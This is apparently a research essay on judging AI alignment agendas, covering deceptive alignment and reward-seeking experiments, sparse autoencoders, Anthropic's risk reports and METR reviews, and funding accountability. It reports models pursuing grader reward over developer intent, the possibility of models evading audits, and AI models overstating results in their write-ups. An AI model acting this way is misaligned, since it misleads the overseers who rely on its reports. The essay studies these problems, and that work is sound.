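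A made-up example shows why, using a score for how strongly the model favours each strategy. A trick that works in only one environment starts at −2, and the general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts at −10. The training budget is enough to raise a score by 10. With one environment, the trick ends at 8 and the general strategy at 0. If the same budget is spread over ten environments, each trick gains only 1 and ends at −1, while the general strategy still gains 10 and ends at 0, ahead of the tricks. This assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may be false. Researchers can test the prediction by training one model on few environments and another on many, with the same training budget, and comparing their Δ.

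### How much of the 2019 idea these experiments test

Hubinger and colleagues claimed that a trained system may pursue something other than its training objective, that it may do so by searching for options that satisfy an objective it represents internally, and that it may hide this until nobody can modify the system. The CoinRun results support only the first claim. Højmark and colleagues come closer to supporting the third, but they do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a deceptively aligned one, which seeks approval to protect another goal.

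In 2019 terms, the CoinRun agent and the later version of o3 fail in nearly opposite ways. The agent did not learn to pursue what earned it reward, while the o3 version pursued reward too faithfully, even though reward differed from what the developers wanted. On a literal reading of the 2019 definitions, much of o3's failure is one of outer alignment.

Some later work deliberately drops the claim about mechanism. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a "motivation" as a way to predict a system's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything inside the system resembles one. The evidence closest to the original idea is Anthropic's finding, described by Højmark and colleagues, that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However,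 this representation is still not an objective the network uses to search among plans.

The experiments therefore test a successor to the 2019 idea. The successor is a better scientific claim because the Olmo result could count against it, but finding no reward-seeking in a model would not rule out deceptive alignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that researchers defined reward-seeking too carelessly and ignored neighbouring motivations that are about as plausible, and it proposes a wider category, "fitness-seeking". Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current systems chase scores as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, but still somewhat incoherent. A wider category will fit more of what models do, so its supporters need to say which behaviour would fall outside it.

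### Five features in two dimensions

The idea about overlapping directions began with an anomalous neuron in an image model, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020 and proposed that a network with more features than neurons stores them in "superposition", as overlapping patterns across many neurons. In m dimensions, only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles.

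Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made this precise in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their simplest example, a tiny network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

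Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, each neighbour wrongly registers cos 72°, or about 0.31, which the network can remove with a threshold. If the features on either side of a third are active, the third registers about 0.62, which is harder to tell from a real signal. If five independent features are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in only 8% of cases. If each is active half the time, this rises to 81%, so superposition is useful only when features are rarely active.

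This gave the idea a missing prediction about when a network would overlap its features. The result was also a success because the network formed a pentagon that nobody had specified. But Elhage and colleagues had chosen the five features themselves. Their experiment showed that superposition can happen, but not how to recognise a feature in a network whose features nobody had chosen.

### Sparse autoencoders as a stand-in

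Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find the features of real models. For a pattern of activity x, an autoencoder finds feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses them to build a reconstruction x̂. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where λ sets how heavily the autoencoder pays for using many features at once. Anyone can measure how accurate and how sparse the result is. Neither number shows that the features are the ones the network uses.

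In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the team forced it to a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. This tested a causal prediction that could have failed. But about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active. And when OpenAI's Leo Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from their own autoencoder, which had 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

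In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually worsened a model's performance by at least that much, and complained that the common way of reporting scores hid this. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought SAEs could still be useful but replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". By then several companies had spent heavily on making SAEs bigger.

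### A practical benchmark and the replies to it

In March 2025, Google DeepMind replaced these scores with a task that someone outside the field might care about, detecting harmful intent. Autoencoders did worse than simple probes. The team also tried an obvious fix, training autoencoders on chat data like the test data. This closed about half the gap, so the prediction behind this fix was partly right, but the probe still did better.

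Defenders replied that this was the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, while a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. The distinction is reasonable, and it leads to a different test, in which autoencoders should find concepts that other methods miss. But accepting it means giving up part of the original hope, that features would also help detect known concepts.

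Anthropic's work on tracing features through a model offers a stronger defence. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Few people expected this kind of planning from a system that produces one word at a time. But the team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

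### A rival explanation in 2026

Cammarata, who helped introduce superposition, now thinks the idea was a mistake, at least for the model where he found it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to the original example, in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. He reports that no later neuron reads the combination, so it was not hiding anything, and that he knows of no other published example. He attributes the early image model's confusing last layer to design faults. After he fixed them, without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret at least 99% of that layer's neurons.

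The two accounts disagree about what a network does when it runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it should pack unrelated features together. Cammarata trained the image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that smaller versions merged related things, so one neuron covered many kinds of car. He also describes a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs.

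From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of what he examined has one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remains unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from his employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some less subjective evidence. It found neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. On LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, highlighted the study's result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, but regretted that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading companies'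 private models.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive. The findings do not contradict the toy models, which showed only that networks can use superposition. They also concern neurons within particular layers, while Templeton and colleagues studied the running total of activity that passes between layers, which has no neurons. The dispute is therefore unresolved, but an independent group could now check the rival predictions.

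Meanwhile, the largest teams have changed what they work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real incidents of bad behaviour and evidence that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their stated reasoning less informative.

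These are good reasons to pursue something else, but they are not evidence that networks lack features. The team was still working on autoencoders in June 2026, when its *Transformer Circuits Thread* carried an update on them. It has also developed other tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the "Jacobian lens", which uses a single linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer. Researchers can use this tool without settling how networks store features.

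### What each idea gave up to become testable

Hubinger's idea became testable when researchers asked what a network would do if two aims required different actions, instead of what was inside it. They used CoinRun as the toy system and Δ as the measurable stand-in. This version left out the idea's account of search and most of its account of deception, which were the parts that made it frightening. Superposition remained a claim about what is inside the network, but "feature" lost its independent meaning and in practice came to mean whatever an autoencoder produced. Researchers could then use a benchmark to show that the autoencoder's output was not much use, but not to show whether the network had features of its own.

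The two groups of researchers also checked their instruments differently. Højmark and colleagues built full-sized language models with known aims, found that their first measure could not identify those aims, and replaced it before they measured o3. Nobody can yet build a large language model with a known list of features, so autoencoder researchers had to use artificial data. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge recovered known features from such data in 2022, which encouraged others to scale up the method. The test on artificial data in which autoencoders found only 9% of the features came in 2026, after researchers had trained autoencoders with tens of millions of features.

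## Whether short time and high stakes change the standard

Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019. Seven years later, in 2026, Højmark and colleagues measured a related trait in one of OpenAI's large models. At that pace, an idea proposed today would reach the same stage in about 2033. Some researchers expect AI to be able to do most research by itself well before then, and conclude that the field should work on what it can test now. Others think that researchers in a hurry are likely to miss the most important problems, and that an early idea may be the only protection against them.

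### The argument from the deadline

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued for testable work in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He thinks understanding alignment thoroughly could easily take many years, and that competition and weak regulation mean nobody can count on developers to wait. He would accept that developers will proceed by trial and error, and he would focus on catching the errors, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

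Under this plan, developers train a model and then audit it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once they find no warning signs, they release the model and keep monitoring it. Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that passes the audits is very likely to be aligned.

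Developers could provide evidence on the hypothesis by publishing how many training attempts each model took. Suppose that half of all attempts produce an aligned model, and that the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. Developers then need about two attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produce an aligned model, they need about ten, and the model that passes has a 49% chance of being misaligned. A long series of failed attempts is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Bowman adds that repeated retraining can select for models that evade the audits, which would increase the risk further.

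He limits the plan to systems roughly as capable as human experts. He expects existing methods to become less adequate for much more capable systems, and hopes AI researchers will by then be helping to find better ones.

There is some evidence that time is short. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. But much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to take part of the case for a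 short deadline on trust.

### The argument from problems nobody can test yet

Adam Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that has not yet appeared, with no patients to study or test drugs on. Scientists normally check their ideas against the world, and engineers try a solution and correct it when it fails, but neither can do this directly with a system that doesn't exist. They can use toy problems and present models if they also argue that the results will carry over. Shimi concluded that the field also needs other ways of gaining knowledge, including ones from theoretical computer science.

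One of his examples starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for simple mathematical models of decision-making. If the environment has certain symmetries, then most ways of rearranging a system's rewards among the possible outcomes make such behaviour the best policy. The theorem does not show which goals training produces, but it suggests that developers are unlikely to avoid the behaviour by luck. Researchers could learn this without building a dangerous system.

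The computer engineer Wei Dai has given a reason to think that a hurried field will choose the wrong problems. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while they know such a problem is unsolved, but an illegible problem, which they find obscure or overlook, won't stop them. Dai argues that solving a legible problem may therefore mainly bring the release forward while the illegible ones remain unsolved. For this reason, he thinks making obscure problems understandable is especially valuable.

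Dai's argument depends on developers waiting to release a system until they have solved its known problems. If competition leads them to release it anyway, as Bowman fears, solving a well-understood problem prevents harm and is worth more than Dai allows. A public record of release decisions would help settle this if it showed which known problems delayed a model, for how long, and which later incidents came from problems that someone had described and developers had ignored.

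Empty ideas are also hard for outsiders to understand, so being hard to understand is not a sign of importance. A better sign is that the problem is becoming clearer, as deceptive alignment has since 2019.

### How much a deadline changes an agenda's value

Suppose one agenda takes two years and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while another takes ten years and would reduce it by 10. Neither is any use unless it finishes before powerful AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is q in each year, an agenda that takes T years and is worth V has an expected value of

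V(1 − q)ᵀ.

| Chance of arrival each year | Two-year agenda | Ten-year agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 18% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The slow agenda is worth more than three times as much as the fast one if AI is likely to take decades, and less than a third as much if AI is likely to arrive within a few years. Higher stakes do not affect the comparison, because they multiply both values by the same factor.

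Uncertainty about the deadline favours the slow agenda. Someone who thinks 5% and 30% equally likely to be the right figure should average the values in those two rows, which gives 1.4 for the fast agenda and 3.1 for the slow one. Averaging the percentages first, to 17.5%, would give 1.4 and 1.5 and wrongly suggest that the agendas are about equal. The slow agenda gets nearly all its value from the possibility that there is plenty of time. A field whose members are unsure how long they have should therefore keep some slow work going, even if most of them expect AI soon.

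The example undervalues slow agendas, because a half-finished one may still produce something useful, but it also favors them by assuming that ten years of work would succeed. A deadline is no reason to think a vague idea is more likely to be right.

### Working on an idea and relying on a safety claim

The argument so far has been about pursuit, in Laudan's sense. High stakes do raise the standard for acceptance, which here means relying on a system. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, a developer should wait a year to remove any risk of catastrophe greater than 0.1%. Running out of time makes the evidence harder to collect but doesn't make the system safer. Bowman argues that audits are the quickest way to reach a given level of confidence, but leaves open what level developers should require.

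Anthropic's safety claims show how far a conclusion can go beyond its evidence. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

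In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

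In Mayo's terms, a method that would probably miss a higher risk has not severely tested the claim that the risk is low. METR's reason for agreeing also may not apply to later models. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that doesn't show that a more capable successor will be safe too, even if the developer trains and monitors it in the same way.

In May, METR (2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from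 the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Numbering the claims, as Anthropic does, helps, but a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" still rules out very little. Bowman's essay describes a better test, in which researchers who know every audit try to build a misaligned model that will pass them all. If they succeed, the audits are inadequate, but if they fail, the developer has gained only modest evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. An outside evaluator could strengthen the test by hiding several such models among ordinary ones and publishing how many the developer's auditors missed.

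Vague early ideas can help auditors apply this higher standard. For example, auditors look for misalignment that shows up only in rare situations, and they do so because someone thought of the possibility before anyone could test for it.

### What AI research labour changes

AI systems can now do much of the work of testing ideas, and *TasteVal* found that they can also choose some experiments more efficiently than experts. A two-year programme of experiments might soon take months. In the example above, halving the time each agenda takes would make the slow one worth 1.7 and the fast one 1.4, even with a 30% chance of arrival each year. But if AI also doubles the speed of progress towards powerful systems, both values return to their original levels, because the same amount of progress happens before each agenda finishes. The slow agenda gains only if AI speeds up alignment research more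 than it speeds up the rest of AI research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why some alignment research may speed up less than other research. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they only have to check whether a number has improved. In ordinary experimental science, they also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation by its further predictions. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as work on the nature of agency or on threats that nobody can yet observe, only by thinking and arguing. People have a poor record of reaching agreement this way. They usually have some reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but they may have less reason to believe this of an AI.

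Carlsmith still thinks automation is worth pursuing. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build safe AI researchers as good as the best human ones without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Such researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI and read its internals. The results would help people judge AI's conceptual work.

Critics fear that this plan requires people to judge alignment work better than they can. In one online exchange, an alignment researcher argued that AI might produce work that looks good to its users but doesn't apply to far more powerful systems, and that people can't safely hand over the problem until they can tell the difference. Another researcher replied that people could check an AI's judgement on other subjects before trusting it with alignment. That might work, but only if an AI that judges well on questions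 with known answers also judges well on questions without them.

Recent results favour caution. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the technique.

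These studies are small, and models are improving quickly. The overstatement is still a warning, because Epoch AI could detect it only by comparing the write-ups with measured performance, and a reader of an AI-written agenda in agent foundations would have no such measurements.

AI can also overwhelm the people who judge proposals. Suppose researchers write 100 proposals a year, of which 5 are good, and reviewers pass 80% of the good ones and 20% of the empty ones. Then 4 good proposals and 19 empty ones pass, so about one in six of those that pass is good. Now suppose AI adds 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and writes so fluently that 40% of its empty ones pass. Reviewers now pass 12 good proposals, three times as many as before, but they also pass 415 empty ones. Only about one in 36 of those that pass is good. If the proposals name experiments, AI can help run those experiments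 and eliminate most of the empty proposals, but if they are purely conceptual, somebody has to read all 427.

A long and careful proposal is no longer evidence that a person has thought about a problem for months, so funders have more reason to ask for a test wherever one is possible and to save their reviewers' time for ideas that can't be tested yet. They could measure how well those reviewers catch flawed agendas by mixing in AI-written ones with a known fatal flaw and counting how many pass review. To learn whether AI can recognise a good conceptual agenda, researchers could give a model only material from before a certain date, ask it to rank the agendas of that time, and compare its ranking with what later work found.

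## Practical ways to hold an early agenda to account

A funder who supports an untested idea for several years still has to decide what to ask for in return. People who want early tests and people who want to shelter new ideas disagree about whether a group can be held accountable for its progress without running tests that its concepts aren't ready for. Researchers, journals and funders have proposed or tried at least six ways to do this, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

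### Publishing the core and the belt

A group that publishes its core in advance can't disown a claim after it fails. Doerig and colleagues did this for the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Their core is the claim that perception and thought arise from many simple units acting together, and that theories of how this happens should be expressed as networks. The belt contains the choices researchers can test and replace, such as how the units connect, what data a network learns from, and which rule adjusts its connections.

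Their core is a language for stating theories, which is neither true nor false, so it is hard to contradict. They expect researchers to abandon a core when preserving it becomes too cumbersome to be productive, which leaves supporters to judge when that has happened. A young group that copies them should include in its core at least one claim that could turn out to be wrong.

### Predictions that reviewers accept before the result

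In a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect any data. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

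A short calculation shows how odd the 96% is. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. If a share t of the hypotheses are true, then

share of positive results = 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t).

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. We would expect a rate of 44% if about half were true. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both.

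However, researchers chose the format themselves, and those who expect an unclear result gain most from a promise to publish, so the two sets of hypotheses may have differed from the start. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format works as intended, and built a database of registered reports and closely matched standard papers to test whether it does.

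The format suits an alignment group that already has a hypothesis and a method. A group with neither can still publish smaller predictions with dates, but no reviewer will have checked whether those predictions are risky.

### Long grants with a fixed review

The economist Gustavo Manso proposed a model in which people explore new approaches if their contract forgives early failure, rewards long-term success and gives them prompt feedback. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing two American funders of biology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually paid for a defined project for three to five years and seldom forgave failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed individual researchers, typically for five years, and let them drop whatever wasn't working. Its first review was lenient, and its second depended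 much more on results. Researchers could submit only five papers for renewal, so they gained nothing by padding the list. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of funding.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to the winners who most resembled the investigators. The investigators published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked below their own least cited earlier work.

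The investigators' flops rose by 35% and their papers by 39%, so flops remained roughly the same share of the total, while the share of top papers rose by about 40%. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the investigators made riskier bets, but their more frequent changes of topic and newer keywords are better evidence of exploration. When they did apply to the NIH, its reviewers also gave their proposals worse scores than the prize winners'.

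The institute looked for scientists who already had an important paper of their own and gave them generous budgets, so the terms of the grant may explain only part of the difference. A newcomer with a vague alignment idea has no such record.

Azoulay and colleagues open with Mario Capecchi, whom NIH reviewers advised in 1980 to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Capecchi worked under NIH, the stricter funder, and by his own account would have lost the money if he had missed the deadline, though his story is usually told as an argument for patience.

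Long grants also depend on the funder still having money in the fifth year. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked in November how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspected that major AI safety funders are heavily exposed to such a fall. One person Chen consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. A funder who promises five years of support can protect the group by setting aside the whole sum at the start.

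Tolerance of failure also has critics. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argued that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambition, and thanked people whose ambitious projects had come to nothing. A commenter, Buck, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead, and wished they had claimed less about their progress. Funders can still penalise researchers for exaggerating their progress, even if they don't penalise them for failing.

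### Paid reviewers and published reviews

The Alignment Journal accepts preprints at any time and in any format. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper, so readers can see what a competent critic thought of it. This matters most for mathematical work that few people can judge. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who could judge such work when it reviewed MIRI.

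Paying reviewers hasn't ended the shortage of them. The journal's public list showed four papers that together needed nine reviewers and had three. Researchers can nominate themselves, so an agenda's supporters may end up reviewing one another. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who understand infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory better than almost anyone but also work on them. The summaries would be easier to interpret if reviewers disclosed which agenda they belong to. A bonus for speed may also encourage quick reviews over careful ones, and the journal is too new for anyone to know whether it does.

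### A code written for safety claims

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of eight norms for alignment research. Under seven of them, researchers should be open about their methods, report failures and conflicts of interest, match claims to evidence, obtain independent checks, preserve their materials, invite attacks on their results and keep a list of what they don't know. The eighth is unclear because the code first describes it as "epistemic hygiene", which includes labelling conjecture as conjecture, but the scoring guide replaces this with relevance to decisions.

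Navaie bases the case for the code partly on the ten-paper pilot that found no independent verification. In the same pilot, four papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for openness. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each norm to see whether the guide was usable. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. The agreement is encouraging, but the overlap is very small, and Navaie picked the papers for variety rather than at random.

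The audit's results also don't quite match its conclusion. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but this was true only of the two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation. The interpretability paper and the robustness paper each scored 1. The norms on which all eight papers scored 0 were full reporting and uncertainty accounting.

Rules written for safety claims would rule out most early ideas, which are not yet developed enough for an adversarial replication. Navaie therefore sorts claims into four tiers. Exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Research that shapes other people's agendas needs a plan written in advance and a replication package. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk must also be independently checked, and the full code applies when a developer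 uses a claim to justify releasing a system. This matches Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance, because the requirements increase as people rely more on the idea.

However, the tiers depend on what a group claims, not on how long it has been working, so a group could remain exploratory for twenty years. Navaie proposes choosing some claims by lottery for independent checks, and says this will stop laboratories from placing their strongest claims in a lower tier. But the lottery covers only the top two tiers, so a claim placed below them cannot be selected.

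The code would also require a group that withholds research material to log what kind it is, who approved withholding it and when they will reconsider. Outsiders could have used such a log to question MIRI's private research before it failed.

### Forecasts and bets

A forecast adds a probability to a prediction. Its reader can score it as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who really believes that the chance is q expects to score

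q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. They therefore do best by stating what they believe.

Forecasts are most useful when outsiders make them too. If supporters of an agenda give a result an 80% chance and outsiders give it 75%, getting that result is hardly evidence for the agenda, because people who doubt the agenda also expected it. If outsiders give it 20%, the result is four times as likely on the supporters' view as on the outsiders' view. Comparing the two forecasts gives a funder a rough measure of how novel a prediction is.

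A bet works similarly, and the two sides must agree on what would settle it before they can place it. Navaie recommends prediction markets, in which people trade on such questions, as a way to reward doubters. But markets need traders, and perhaps only five people understand a new agenda. Both sides of a bet also have to care about the result. In the 2021 dispute over MIRI's attitude to experiments, Yudkowsky thought the proposed test case had no clear relevance to alignment, so winning a bet on it would have persuaded nobody.

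AI may be able to take the place of the missing outsiders. One of the people Chen consulted said that AIs are now "superhuman at forecasting", and a language model has done better than experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks. A funder could get a probability from several models before every test at almost no cost. But skill at questions that can be settled within months doesn't show that the models can judge a whole agenda.

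### A record for an invented agenda

A group can combine most of these devices on one page. Lakatos wanted scientists to be open about a programme's record, and a funder can ask for that record from the first day. In the invented agenda below, supporters hope to detect a harmful plan inside a language model before the model acts on it.

| Item | Entry on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Core | When a model settles on a plan, it holds the plan in a lasting pattern of internal activity, and it uses similar patterns for similar plans in unrelated tasks. |
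| Belt | The pattern is complete by the end of the prompt. One layer holds it. A linear probe can read it. |
| First prediction | A probe trained on coding tasks will tell whether the model is about to start with the hardest or the easiest step in at least 75% of 400 travel-planning tasks. A program that reads only the prompt manages 60%. |
| Date | 30 June 2027. Another laboratory runs the test. |
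| Forecasts of success | The group says 70%. Five outsiders chosen by the funder average 10%. |
| Failure | 65% or less. Between 65% and 75%, the group may repeat the test once. |
| Stopping rule | Money for new work ends after two revisions in a row without a successful new prediction, or on 31 December 2029 if none has succeeded. Six months' pay follows for writing up. |

The test is severe because a probe no better than the program that reads the prompt would have less than one chance in a million of reaching 75%. The stopping rule is stricter than Lakatos's own standard, but it applies only to this funder's money, so anyone else may continue the work.

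If a group's idea is still too vague for the prediction row, the group can instead enter a date by which it will define the idea, and predict that outsiders will agree on how to apply the definition. Others can then hold the group to that commitment within a year, without the group running an experiment that nobody could interpret.

### Three answers to a failed prediction

Suppose the probe gets 61%. The group keeps its core and revises its belt.

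In a progressive revision, the group proposes that the model completes its plan only while writing the first twenty words of its answer. The group could then just move the probe, but it also makes a new prediction. If researchers overwrite the pattern for one plan with the pattern for the other, the model should switch plans in at least half of cases, while a random pattern of the same size should rarely cause a switch. The group gives this prediction a 60% chance of being right, and the outsiders give it 15%. Six months later, the model switches in 58% of cases, and the random pattern almost never causes a switch.

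The forecasts show roughly how much the group has recovered. Let the group's figures stand for the chances of success if the core is true, and the outsiders' for the chances if it is false. A funder who began with 10% confidence in the core should have dropped to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

after the failure, and the later success brings this back to about 13%. The agenda is slightly more credible than when it began. That may be enough to justify another grant, but no developer should rely on the probe.

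In an empty revision, the group says that the pattern is "distributed and context-dependent", and that the travel tasks did not involve genuine planning. It then defines genuine planning as the kind that leaves a pattern. The revised claim is compatible with the score of 61%, but it would be equally compatible with 50% or 90%. The group could disguise this by predicting that a bigger probe will do a little better. If the outsiders give that prediction a 90% chance of being right, its success earns the group almost no credit. With or without the prediction, the revision counts as one of the two that the stopping rule allows.

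In a blocked revision, the group argues that the model was too weak to plan far ahead. It predicts that the probe will reach 75% on models that can work alone for several days, but only a few companies can examine such models internally, and they have refused access. If the obstacle is real, this is a stagnant programme in Branahl's sense. The record should name the event that would end the pause, such as the release of a comparable model that anyone can download. Until then, the funder stops paying for experiments, and the pause doesn't count as a failed revision.

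The group now has a reason to claim that it is blocked, so the funder should look for a weaker test. The revision implies that the probe should improve as models get better at long tasks, and the group can check this on three or four existing models. If the score stays at 61% on all of them, the excuse looks much weaker. The revision would have been more convincing if the group had listed the model's ability as part of its belt before the first test.

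### How a group could game the record

A group can register a "prediction" after privately running the experiment and seeing the result, since an experiment on a language model may take only an afternoon. Under Navaie's code, researchers should publish digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal later changes to a file but not an earlier secret run. In the invented example, the other laboratory should choose the 400 tasks after the group has handed over its probe, so that the group cannot run the test in advance.

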